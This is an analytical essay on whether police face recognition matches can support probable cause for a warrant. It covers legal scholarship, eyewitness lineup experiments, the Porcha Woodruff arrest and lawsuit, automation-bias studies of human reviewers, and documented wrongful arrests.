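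Michael Rich, another legal scholar, takes the middle position that an automated prediction cannot establish probable cause alone but may count as part of the totality of the circumstances. As Brennan-Marquez quotes him, the Fourth Amendment requires attention to the "whole picture". A program can use only the kinds of information its designers gave it, while a person can always, at least potentially, take account of something new. Rich adds that a high average rate of guilt across a group does not justify searching every member. If police search five people who are almost certainly guilty and five who are almost certainly innocent, they cannot defend all ten searches on the ground that half the group was guilty.

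Rich's position fits *Gates* best, but it is not obvious why a prediction that is too weak alone should become strong enough when an officer adds one trivial fact. If the police look for other evidence and find nothing either way, the chance that the suspect is guilty may hardly change. The best defence of Rich's rule is that it makes the police look for more evidence, and they may find an alibi. Selbst points out that adding a fact the program has already used counts it twice. If a tool flagged a man partly because of an old drug conviction, an affidavit that lists the conviction beside the prediction looks stronger than it is. The magistrate can notice this only if the affidavit names the tool's inputs.

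### Whether a face match is different

The Contraband Detector infers from facts about a home that somebody there is probably breaking the law, without starting from a known crime. A face search starts with a recording of a crime, or at least a picture of somebody connected to one, and suggests who the person is. Anybody can therefore understand the reason for a match, which is that Doe looks like the burglar.

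Berman draws a distinction that supports treating face matches and predictive models differently. DNA tests, radar guns and drug dogs may also be black boxes, she writes, but they address questions of fact, such as whether a sample from a crime scene matches the defendant. A predictive model is used to go further and determine whether a set of facts amounts to suspicion. Whether Doe is the man in the pharmacy is a question of fact, so on this view the police could use a face match as they use a DNA match. Berman also allows that some DNA evidence may be strong enough to escape her objection to statistics. If a man's DNA is at the scene and he was never there, something unusual must have carried it there.

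The same test gives a less favourable result for many face searches. A long list without a threshold, like Michigan's, can lead the police to the wrong man without anything unusual having happened, because nearly every entry was bound to be wrong. A search with a loose threshold and a gallery of millions will also routinely return strangers. These mistakes resemble the one about the bus company's market share. With a clear picture, a strict threshold and a small gallery, a wrong match would be surprising enough that people would look for a cause, such as a twin or a mislabelled photograph. A magistrate cannot tell which kind of match is in the affidavit without the details of the search.

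Berman also wants suspicion to rest on what people have done, not on who they are. A face match links someone to a particular act, but the evidence is his face and the presence of his picture in a gallery. Williams was in Michigan's gallery only because he held a driving licence. An innocent person whom an eyewitness picks out by mistake is in much the same position, though. If this is an objection to face matches, it also applies to eyewitness identifications, which courts accept.

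Evidence about identity can still fail to single anybody out. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), an informant told federal agents that a man called "Blackie Toy", who ran a laundry on Leavenworth Street, was selling heroin. The agents went there and arrested James Wah Toy, the owner of Oye's Laundry. The Supreme Court held that they lacked probable cause. According to Berman, the agents knew from the tip only to look for a laundry on that street, and nothing showed that James Wah Toy was the man the informant meant. A blurred probe image can similarly leave the police unable to tell who the person in it is.

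A later case, *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), is closer to the problem of a candidate list. Police found crack cocaine and about $700 in a car with three men in it. None of them would say whose drugs they were, and the officers arrested all three. Pringle argued that a one-in-three chance was not enough for probable cause. The Court upheld his arrest because it was reasonable to think the men were dealing drugs together. As Brennan-Marquez notes, this allowed the Court to avoid deciding whether a one-in-three chance was enough. That reasoning does not apply to John Doe and the other two candidates, who may never have met. At most one of them is the man on camera, so arresting all three would mean arresting at least two people for a burglary they did not commit.

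## Corroboration after a face search

Under *Gates*, facts that the police establish independently can make up for what a magistrate doesn't know about a source. After a face search, detectives often look for that support by showing a witness a photo lineup that includes the match. According to Argueta and colleagues, the witness's choice seems to have been the only evidence besides the match in many of the known wrongful arrests. The software and the witness both went by the same person's face, so the witness's choice is less independent than it looks.

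### How a match and a witness can be wrong together

Suppose a passer-by saw the burglar from the invented affidavit leave the pharmacy, and later picks John Doe out of six photographs. We would expect this if Doe is the burglar, but it may also happen if he is innocent, because the resemblance that put him on the candidate list may also lead the passer-by to pick him.

A magistrate can judge any follow-up evidence by asking how often it would turn up if the matched person were the culprit, and how often if he were an innocent person whom the search had returned. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the weight of the evidence. In terms of odds, where a 25 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 3,

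odds afterwards = odds before × weight

A witness is more likely to pick this innocent lookalike by mistake than, say, a neighbour with an old conviction, so the witness's choice carries less weight, however careful and honest the witness is.

Some other kinds of evidence do not depend on what a suspect looks like. Resembling the burglar does not make an innocent man more likely to have the pharmacy's stolen stock in his flat, his fingerprint on the drug cabinet, or a record that places his phone nearby at the time. An alibi can also clear a suspect despite a resemblance. In Kentucky, a face match led to the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

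Independent evidence can still be weak. Doe might have bought the stock from the thief, or touched the cabinet while repairing it, but a false match makes neither explanation more likely. A lineup choice can still have value even though it depends on looks, if the witness met the culprit. Unlike Katherine Johnston, such a witness has a memory that the software never used.

### Lineups built around a wrong match

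In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues reported an experiment on how often people pick the lookalike. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and used police booking photographs of Black men, eight of whom played the culprit. For each culprit, the ArcFace recognition model searched galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. The researchers excluded every picture of the culprit, so the top-ranked face was always an innocent man's.

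They put that face in a lineup with five fillers, who represent people the police know to be innocent. Every lineup for a given culprit used the same fillers. These fillers resembled the culprit only moderately, ranking 21st to 25th in similarity among the remaining candidates in the 5,000-image gallery.

Participants first learned the culprit's face by sorting eight photographs into two piles, four of him and four of other men. They could not continue until they had sorted them correctly. After a minute's break they saw six lineup pictures, one at a time, and said whether each showed the man. Some lineups contained the culprit and the rest contained one of the lookalikes:

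| Person in the suspect's place | Participants picked him | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Top match from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Top match from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Top match from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Participants picked the lookalike only slightly more often than the average filler with the two smaller galleries, but more than twice as often with the largest.

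These results give a rough weight for a lineup choice. Participants picked the culprit 6.7 times as often as the lookalike when the lookalike came from the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as often when it came from the largest. In the earlier example of a search of ten million people, each candidate had on average a 31 per cent chance of being the culprit. A weight of 6.7 would raise that to 75 per cent, and a weight of 2.7 to 55 per cent. For a gallery the size of Michigan's, a weight of 2.7 would raise the chance from 8 per cent to only about 20 per cent. Galleries that large contain closer lookalikes than the experiment's did, so the true weight could be lower still.

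A magistrate should also hear about a witness who does not pick the match from a lineup. Participants failed to pick the culprit in 45 per cent of lineups and failed to pick the closest lookalike in 80 per cent, so a witness's failure to pick the match ought to cut the odds that the match is the culprit by a little under half.

Gallery size alone may not have caused the jump at 24,000 images. Going from 500 to 5,000 had made almost no difference, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the photo collection. Participants had also studied the culprit's face only minutes earlier, whereas a robbery victim may have glimpsed it days before. The software's top match always went into the lineup, but police normally have an examiner choose from the list. The researchers doubt that an examiner would change the result, because the leading candidates from a large gallery all tend to look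 more like the culprit than those from a small one.

Their finding about confidence is weaker. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average confidence of participants who picked someone was 5.80 with the smallest gallery, 5.44 with the middle one and 6.18 with the largest. Only the difference between the middle and largest galleries was statistically clear, and the averages include people who picked a filler.

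### The arrest of Porcha Woodruff

A face match and a lineup choice were also the main evidence of identity against Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023. Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the facts in *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025).

At about 8 p.m. on January 29, 2023, Laurence Walker called 911 from a liquor store. He had picked up a woman he did not know in his car and spent part of the day with her. When he dropped her off, she got into a black Tahoe. A man got out, told Walker she had left her phone in Walker's car, and drew a gun when Walker stepped out to look. The man drove away in Walker's Chevrolet with his phone and wallet. Walker described the woman as Black and slim, about 5 feet 4 inches tall, with long brown and blond hair. He said they had drunk liquor together and he had passed out, and he suspected she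 had drugged him.

The next day a woman returned Walker's phone to a petrol station, where a camera recorded her. Officer LaShauntia Oliver, who led the investigation, thought the woman fitted Walker's description and asked for a face search. The probe image therefore showed the woman who had returned the phone, and at that point only Walker's verbal description connected her with the carjacking.

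The search on February 2 returned 73 candidates. An investigator named Nathan Howell narrowed them down to Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. According to the ACLU's brief in the case, the gallery consisted of arrest photographs and had held more than five million some years earlier. The woman in the probe image was looking to one side, and a hat covered her forehead and eyebrows.

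Police obtained two other leads the same day. Walker told Oliver that the woman was called "Trinidad". Officers also caught a man named Daniel White driving the stolen car. When they showed him a picture of the woman, he too called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. The name might have been an alias, but it gave police a way to look for her without relying on anyone's judgement of a face. Levy's account of the investigation mentions no attempt to find her on Facebook.

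On February 3 Walker looked at six photographs. Woodruff's was a booking photograph from 2015, not the picture that the search had found. He picked her and said he had seen the woman in person "for multiple hours". Oliver requested an arrest warrant the next day, and a magistrate signed it. Oliver also wrote in her request that Walker believed he had been drugged and that video showed him behaving as if he had been, so the magistrate had some reason to doubt Walker's memory of the woman.

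Officers arrested Woodruff on the morning of February 16, when she was eight months pregnant. As soon as Oliver saw her, she realised that Woodruff was not the woman in the video, who did not look pregnant. Woodruff also had a large rose tattoo on her right arm. Oliver testified that she told a superior and a magistrate about the mistake, but did not think she could disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. A court dismissed the charges on March 7.

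### Whether the face match tainted the lineup

Woodruff sued Oliver for false arrest, malicious prosecution and causing emotional distress. In December 2024 the ACLU, which was not a party to the case, filed an amicus brief arguing that Walker's choice could not establish probable cause.

Witnesses make many more mistakes when the culprit is not in the lineup. The brief therefore argues that police should have good grounds to suspect someone before they show that person's picture to a witness, and it cites the American Law Institute, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, for this principle. A face match does not supply those grounds, because the culprit may not be in the gallery. The person matched also probably looks more like the culprit than the five fillers an officer picks by hand. Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert on eyewitnesses, had made the same criticism of the lineup in Robert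 Williams's case. The ACLU concluded that such a lineup is too suggestive to produce a reliable identification, and that without a reliable identification Oliver had no probable cause.

Detroit's police chief conceded in August 2023 that a face match could taint a lineup. Under the Williams settlement, the department now requires independent evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup, and again before requesting a warrant. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 also requires other evidence before a lineup.

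The ACLU is right that lookalikes attract mistaken choices, as the Notre Dame experiment later supported, but its conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Even with the largest gallery, participants picked the culprit 2.7 times as often as the lookalike, so a lineup can still strengthen a match that was already good. Woodruff's match was poor because it came from an awkward image and a list of 73 people.

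Levy found the ACLU's account of the technology compelling. She noted the low quality of the image, the hat, the chance that Trinidad was not in the gallery, and studies showing more false matches for women, young people and people of colour. Nobody had explained how Howell got from 73 candidates to one. Levy also described the evidence that a lineup is unlikely to correct a false match.

She nevertheless declined to decide whether the match had tainted the lineup. Woodruff had said on the record that she was not adopting the ACLU's argument, and courts usually consider only the arguments the parties make. *Woodruff* is therefore not authority for treating a face match and a lineup choice together as probable cause.

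On August 5, 2025, Levy ruled for Oliver on the arguments Woodruff did make. A magistrate's warrant normally protects an officer from a false arrest claim, unless the warrant plainly lacked support or the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the magistrate about something that mattered.

Woodruff argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have revealed the pregnancy. Levy answered that whether an affidavit supports a warrant depends on what is written in it. Woodruff cited no law requiring Oliver to investigate further when Oliver knew of no evidence of innocence.

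Woodruff also complained that the affidavit had left out her pregnancy, the age of the lineup photograph and her tattoo. Oliver had not known about the pregnancy. Another detective had chosen the photograph, and nothing showed that Oliver knew how old it was. The tattoo is a harder point because Oliver had read a criminal record that listed one on Woodruff's upper right arm, and had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy reasoned that the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of view, so leaving it out of the affidavit might have been careless but was not reckless. That may be a fair reason not to hold Oliver liable, but a magistrate deciding whether the two women were the same person would still have wanted to know about the tattoo.

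In a footnote, Levy added that even if the face match had made the warrant defective, Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violate a clearly established right. Nobody had cited an earlier case that would have warned Oliver. Levy called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons".

Woodruff's lawyer, Ivan Land, said he planned to appeal, according to Michigan Public (2025). Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* described an appeal as under way. NACDL's *Ohio v Tolbert Brief* (2026), filed in April, lists the decision without later history, which suggests that no appeals court had ruled by then.

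### How much other follow-up should count

Detectives can support a match in other ways, and the same comparison between culprits and innocent lookalikes helps to grade them:

| Follow-up | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own comparison of the pictures | Almost none | A lookalike will look similar to the officer too |
| Social media photograph | Little, if it shows only a face | It is another picture of the same lookalike |
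| Similar build | Little | Many people of the same age and sex share it |
| Home in the same city | None to moderate | It depends on where the people in the gallery live |
| Phone at the scene | High, if the record is precise | Few innocent people in the gallery were there |

An officer who compares the pictures again may notice a difference that the examiner missed, which would be useful. The officer's agreement with the examiner is much less useful, even ignoring that the officer knows the software has already selected this person.

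A social media photograph deserves more weight when it shows something besides the face, such as the suspect wearing the culprit's unusual jacket a day before the crime. A recent photograph may also rule out a suspect. The team that arrested Woodruff had a file with her business's Facebook profile and additional photographs. If any of them were recent, checking them before requesting the warrant might have revealed that she was pregnant.

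Build is similarly more useful for ruling people out than for identifying them. Thousands of women in Detroit must be slim and about 5 feet 4 inches tall, but a woman six inches taller could not have been the woman Walker described unless he was badly mistaken.

The value of a home address varies most. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who commit burglaries in a city live there. If the gallery holds people arrested in that city, 60 per cent of the innocent matches may live there too, so a local address has a weight of 1 and doesn't change the probability that the candidate is the burglar. In a statewide gallery where only 6 per cent of people live in the city, the weight would be 10, which is more than a lineup choice had in the experiment. It would often be lower in practice, because false matches tend to share the culprit's ethnicity and people of the same ethnicity often live in the same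 places. If the examiner chose the candidate partly because he lived nearby, listing the address as separate support in the affidavit counts it twice.

Phone records are most useful when they locate the phone precisely. A record that puts the phone somewhere in the city that afternoon is little more useful than a home address. Suppose a record puts the phone inside the shop during a four-minute robbery, that 80 per cent of robbers carry their phones, and that one innocent match in a thousand would have been there. The weight is then 800, enough to raise an 8 per cent chance to about 99 per cent. These figures are invented, and somebody else may have been carrying the phone, but no plausible resemblance between two faces could add as much weight.

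Police may need a warrant to obtain such records, since *Chatrie* treated acquiring location data from Google as a search. A weak match may not justify that warrant either. Oliver obtained a warrant for Woodruff's phone records only after the arrest, to "clear her even more", and never used it.

Checks can also count against a match. In ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), Dillon alleges that after a face search, an officer left several pieces of evidence against the match out of an affidavit. The culprit was supposedly a regular at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers. A search of licence plate reader records had indicated that his vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident. This is one side's account, and Dillon could have travelled in another car. But the plate search tested the match without relying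 on his face, and a magistrate who isn't told about it will think the match is better supported than it is.

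## Automation bias in the people who check the match

Police departments normally have someone review a face match before detectives act on it. Merino and colleagues quote guidelines from an association of big-city American police chiefs that call this review "arguably the most important" step. Both Detroit matches passed this review. A manager approved Jennifer Coulson's choice of Robert Williams, and two colleagues approved Nathan Howell's choice of Porcha Woodruff.

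A reviewer adds information only by accepting right matches more often than wrong ones. As with a lineup choice, the weight of his agreement is the rate at which he accepts right matches divided by the rate at which he accepts wrong ones. A reviewer who approved every match would have a weight of 1, so his approval would give a magistrate no information about whether a match was right.

### What automation bias is

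Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and discount evidence against it. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites that review when describing examiners who let the technology replace their judgement instead of adding to it.

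People also approve wrong matches for reasons other than automation bias. Suppose a second analyst has to check the choice of John Doe in the invented pharmacy case. She shows automation bias if she thinks the ear looks wrong but accepts Doe because the program gave him 0.91. If she glances at the match and signs without checking it properly because the program is usually right, she is complacent. If a detective has told her that Doe has burgled shops before, and she then notices only the resemblances, she shows confirmation bias, which can occur without a program. She may also compare the faces carefully, with no hints from anyone, and still be wrong because strangers are hard to tell apart. Hiding the score might prevent automation bias, but it would not help her tell strangers apart.

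### Comparing strangers without any hints

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how hard it is to check matches without being influenced by the program's ranking. A commercial program searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces and left out the scores to hide the ranking. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was missing.

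The 24 passport staff who checked lists of possible face matches as part of their job got 48.1 per cent right, while 48 students and members of the public got 47.6 per cent. Seven specialist examiners got 69.1 per cent. Staff with longer service did no better, and individual staff scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. A third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly, but students in an earlier round were wrong more than half the time with adults too. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had already found that officers wrongly accepted 14 per cent of photographs of someone other than the person in front of them.

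Police reviewers often have longer lists. Coulson's list had 243 candidates, and Clare Garvie reported in the affidavit from NACDL that the New York police system returned 200 or more. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. With longer lists, the examiners found the right person less often and picked a wrong one more often.

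Police reviewers also have worse pictures. Merino and colleagues asked 100 untrained students and university employees to compare a clear photograph with a degraded one in 320 pairs. Participants were right 66 per cent of the time with 30 pixels between the eyes, 64 per cent at 20 pixels, 58 per cent at 15 and 36 per cent at 5. Yet their average certainty, on a scale that counts a definite answer as 100 per cent and "unsure" as zero, fell only from 79 to 71 per cent. The researchers seem to have counted "unsure" as wrong, which exaggerates the drop in accuracy at 5 pixels. Even so, the certainty figure implies that at most about 51 per cent of the definite or probable answers at that resolution were right.

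The image of the Shinola thief had 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. At 20 pixels, participants accepted 63 per cent of the true pairs and at most 37 per cent of the false ones, so their agreement had a weight of at least 1.7, which is low. A trained examiner might do better, but training is not enough for the worst pictures. In an older experiment that Merino and colleagues summarise, 17 forensic experts got at least 94 per cent right with the clearest surveillance images and about half right with the poorest.

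Better software also makes the reviewer's job harder because the innocent people it returns look more like the culprit. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this by showing 801 untrained volunteers good photographs of different people whom one of four commercial programs had scored as similar. The volunteers did not see the program's answer. They wrongly said "same person" for 8.5 per cent of the pairs that would pass only a loose threshold, with a false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and for 21 per cent of the pairs that would pass a strict threshold, with a rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. They accepted 67 per cent of the pairs that did show the same person.

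These figures give a reviewer's agreement a weight of 7.9 at the loose threshold and 3.2 at the strict one. Both weights may be too low, since the true pairs were the hardest the researchers had. They may also be too high, since the false pairs came from only about 2,100 people and a gallery of millions would contain closer lookalikes. The experiment is still good evidence that human review can be useful, because untrained people caught about four in five of the most convincing false matches when they judged for themselves.

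### When the program answers first

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343. Everyone judged the same 12 pairs of faces. A control group saw no labels. For the others, each pair carried a label saying "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair with one label and half saw it with the other, so any difference in their answers came from the label and not from the faces. The last column of the table divides the second by the third:

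| Label on the pair | Said "same" when it was the same person | Said "same" when it was somebody else | Weight of "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 3.9 |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before saying "same", but did not measurably affect how well they could tell faces apart. If a candidate has a 31 per cent chance of being the culprit, as in the earlier example of a gallery of ten million, agreement from an unprompted reviewer raises that to 62 per cent. Agreement from a reviewer who has seen a "same person" label raises it to 56 per cent. This is a modest loss, and the weights given to the reviewers' agreement are rough estimates.

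Volunteers more often said they distrusted identifications made by other people than those made by a computer, but both influenced them equally. A second police reviewer who knows only that a colleague chose the suspect may therefore be no more independent than one who has seen the software's score.

Telling reviewers to ignore the machine does not reliably remove its influence. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that on-screen labels affected people's answers even when they were told to disregard them. The influence also grows when less of the face is visible. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that an algorithm's answer influenced people more when the faces were masked. Surveillance images also often show only part of the face, as in the Shinola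 case.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration of people repeating a machine's answer. The 129 participants saw each of 78 pairs of photographs for two, five or ten seconds. After the photographs disappeared, they judged whether the faces matched. They then learned what a simulated program had decided and answered again without another look at the faces. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the program was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

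Participants were right 65.3 per cent of the time alone and 78.9 per cent with the program's help, so following it was mostly sensible. But on the six pairs the program got wrong, the number of correct answers fell by 31 to 45 per cent, depending on how long the faces had been visible. Participants who switched had learned only what the program had decided, and nothing more about the faces. Those who were unsure switched most often. Participants who had called their first answer a guess changed it to the program's wrong answer a third of the time, while those who had been definite did so 7 per cent of the time.

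*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested people using mistakes made by a real face-matching program. In the first experiment, 94 participants did worse with wrong advice than they did on average without advice. Automation bias may not explain the whole difference, because pairs of faces that a program gets wrong may also be unusually hard for people. Telling participants that the program was 95 per cent or only 70 per cent accurate made no clear difference to how well they did. In a third experiment, with 75 people, adding a similarity percentage to the program's answer raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point but did not help participants catch the program's errors.

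### Scores, rankings and criminal records

According to Garvie's affidavit, American systems usually rank the candidates, and some show a confidence score beside each one. Stewart and Kukucka tested how such details affect reviewers. They showed 149 online participants a surveillance picture of a real suspect and three faces that a search had supposedly returned. All three faces belonged to other people who looked similar to the suspect and were presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84.

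On a seven-point scale of resemblance, participants gave the face with the highest score an average of 4.21, the middle one 3.58 and the lowest 3.20. The scores did not affect whom they chose. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, about a third chose each face. If an affidavit mentions a reviewer's impression of a "strong resemblance", the score on the screen could have influenced that impression, even if it did not affect which face the reviewer chose.

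In a second task, with a different suspect, the random detail was biographical. One man had supposedly committed similar crimes and recently left prison on parole, another had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51 per cent chose the man on parole. Another 26 per cent chose the man who had been in prison, which gave him a perfect alibi, so some of them were probably not paying attention. Most did badly on a later memory check. The participants were mostly white, and the faces were white in the first task and Black in the second, so the experiment cannot show that a criminal record influences people more than a score does.

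The second task shows contextual bias, in which irrelevant facts affect a comparison. This bias matters for affidavits because many galleries consist of arrest photographs. If an old conviction influenced the examiner's choice and the affidavit also lists it, a judge who relies on both the match and the conviction counts the conviction twice.

Rankings can bias experts too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled fingerprint search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

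*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) found less reason to worry about scores. The researchers built a copy of the Italian police's face search system, which always returns 50 candidates. Showing similarity percentages did not significantly change the overall performance of their 180 untrained participants, but each version of the task had only 20 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Among people who viewed the faces one at a time, false alarms on lists without the right person rose from 24 per cent with no percentages to 44 per cent with them, and to 52 per cent when the researchers also told participants to ignore them, though this pattern was not statistically significant. The layout had a clearer effect on lists without the right person, where the false alarm rate was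 28 per cent when participants saw the faces in a grid and 41 per cent when they saw them in a column of four.

### When people and programs do better together

A person and a program may still be more accurate together than either is alone. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, reanalysed the ratings that 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners, had given to 84 pairs of faces. They averaged each person's ratings with those a program had separately given the same pairs. They measured accuracy as the chance of rating a random pair of the same person's faces as more alike than a random pair of different people's faces, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

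The program alone scored 0.947. Combining its ratings with each person's in turn gave an average of 0.962, although about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the program alone. The best average, 0.969, came from combining the ratings only when the person's accuracy was within 0.092 of the program's, and otherwise using the program alone. A person noticeably less accurate than the program could therefore still improve the result, presumably because people and programs make different mistakes.

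A second test gave similar results with 184 people, including 57 forensic examiners and 13 super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The best cut-off in that test was 0.188, twice as large as in the first, so a police department could not take its cut-off directly from the study.

The method works only if the person judges without knowing the program's answer, someone has tested both so that the department knows whether their accuracy is close enough, and the person's doubts can lower the combined rating. Reviewers who interact with a program usually do not meet these conditions. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), participants had help from a program that was right every time, but none matched its accuracy because people sometimes overruled correct answers.

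Detectives seldom work under these conditions. A detective normally receives one name and one photograph after the software and an examiner have chosen them. Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police combine separate judgements as Phillips and colleagues did. Few users have much training either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

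A department could come closer to these conditions at little cost. White and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers by testing how well they match faces. Balsdon and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, built such a test from passport photographs. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and criminal records, shuffling the candidates, and having a second examiner judge without knowing whom the first one chose. They also suggest adding a few faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it, so that picking one would reveal a mistake, as picking a filler does in a lineup.

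### What an officer's agreement adds

An officer who writes "I compared the photographs and they show the same man" seems to offer a first-hand observation, which courts normally presume reliable. How much the comparison adds to the match depends on what the officer knew beforehand.

Suppose an officer judging alone would accept 70 per cent of right matches and 19 per cent of wrong ones, like the volunteers who saw no label. His agreement has a weight of 3.7. Now suppose he learns of the match first and accepts it in 40 per cent of the cases where he would otherwise have rejected it. Participants in the experiment by Hua and colleagues lost roughly that share of their correct answers when the program was wrong. The officer will accept 82 per cent of right matches but also 51 per cent of wrong ones, and the weight of his agreement drops to 1.6. If a match had a 31 per cent chance of being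 right, his agreement would raise that to only 42 per cent, instead of 62.

If an officer rejects a match despite the software, his rejection is as informative as if he had judged without it. Deferring to the software removes the same proportion of his rejections whether the match is right or wrong, so the ratio of correct to mistaken rejections stays the same. A magistrate who hears that a reviewer doubted the match should therefore give that doubt at least as much weight as if the reviewer had judged without the software.

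The existing rules for informants cover an officer who looks at the photographs after hearing about the match. He resembles an informant who has heard another informant's story, so his agreement is weak corroboration. It would be stronger if he had recorded his opinion before learning whom the software had identified, and if the affidavit stated this. Even then, he and the software could both be wrong if the person matched is a close lookalike.

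Almost no research has tested whether magistrates defer to a face match. The participants in the face-matching experiments described here were mostly students, volunteers, passport staff and forensic examiners, and all of them looked at faces. A magistrate may see only an officer's sentence about a "hit". Magistrates may be more sceptical than volunteers because they weigh evidence for a living, or less sceptical because they cannot see how blurred the picture was. Researchers could test this by giving magistrates two versions of an affidavit, identical except that the suspect's name comes from a face search in one and an anonymous caller in the other, and comparing how many sign the warrant for each version.

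## Documented wrongful arrests

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler, in *more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, counted 14 publicly known cases in which American police had arrested someone because of a wrong face match. By July the ACLU, where both writers work, had counted 15. The latest addition appears to be Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, who spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville, Florida. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

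The total depends on which cases are counted. The names the ACLU has published do not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kylese Perryman or Jason Vernau. Vizcay Osorio was accused of cheque fraud in Kentucky. Perryman sued in Minnesota after police arrested him for carjackings and robberies that, according to the ACLU of Minnesota, he did not commit. The software identified Vernau correctly, but he had committed no crime. Adding these three would bring the count to 18.

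### What would have stopped eight of the arrests

Much of the information about these cases comes from lawsuits, so some of it is one side's account. For eight of the people arrested, the table gives a fact that should have made the police hesitate, the question one would ask about an informant to uncover it, and the evidence for it.

| Person | Reason to hesitate | Question that leads to it | Evidence |
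|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Killinger | The officer trusted a casino's software because he trusted the casino | How reliable is the source? | Officer's testimony |
| Christopher Gatlin | A hood and mask hid much of the culprit's face | How does it know? | Police video and court record |
| Angela Lipps | The picture searched came from a fake identity card | How does it know? | Police chief's admission, partly disputed |
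| Nijeer Parks | DNA and fingerprints pointed to another man | What have police confirmed? | Documents from his lawsuit |
| Robert Dillon | The culprit was a regular customer 300 miles from Dillon's home | What have police confirmed? | Allegation in his lawsuit |
| Michael Oliver | Tattoos covered his arms, unlike the suspect's | What have police confirmed? | ACLU's account |
| Trevis Williams | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect | What have police confirmed? | ACLU's account |
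| Randal Quran Reid | He had never been to Louisiana, where the crime took place | What have police confirmed? | ACLU's account |

Police could have caught the last three errors without any knowledge of software. Detroit police arrested Oliver in July 2019 after a face match and a photo lineup, and held him for three days. New York police arrested Williams in April 2025, though measuring his height would have cleared him. Officers in Georgia arrested Reid in November 2022 on a Louisiana warrant for stealing luxury purses, and he spent nearly a week in jail, according to Common Dreams. He had been far from anything in the case, and a few questions about where he had been might have cleared him.

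### Trusting whoever passed on the match

On September 17, 2023, face recognition software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, labeled Jason Killinger a "100% match" for a man the casino had barred for sleeping on the premises. Officer Richard Jager arrested Killinger there. In the body camera recording quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, Jager considers that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger" but finds the two men "strikingly similar". Killinger was in fact a lookalike, a possibility that the resemblance could not rule out.

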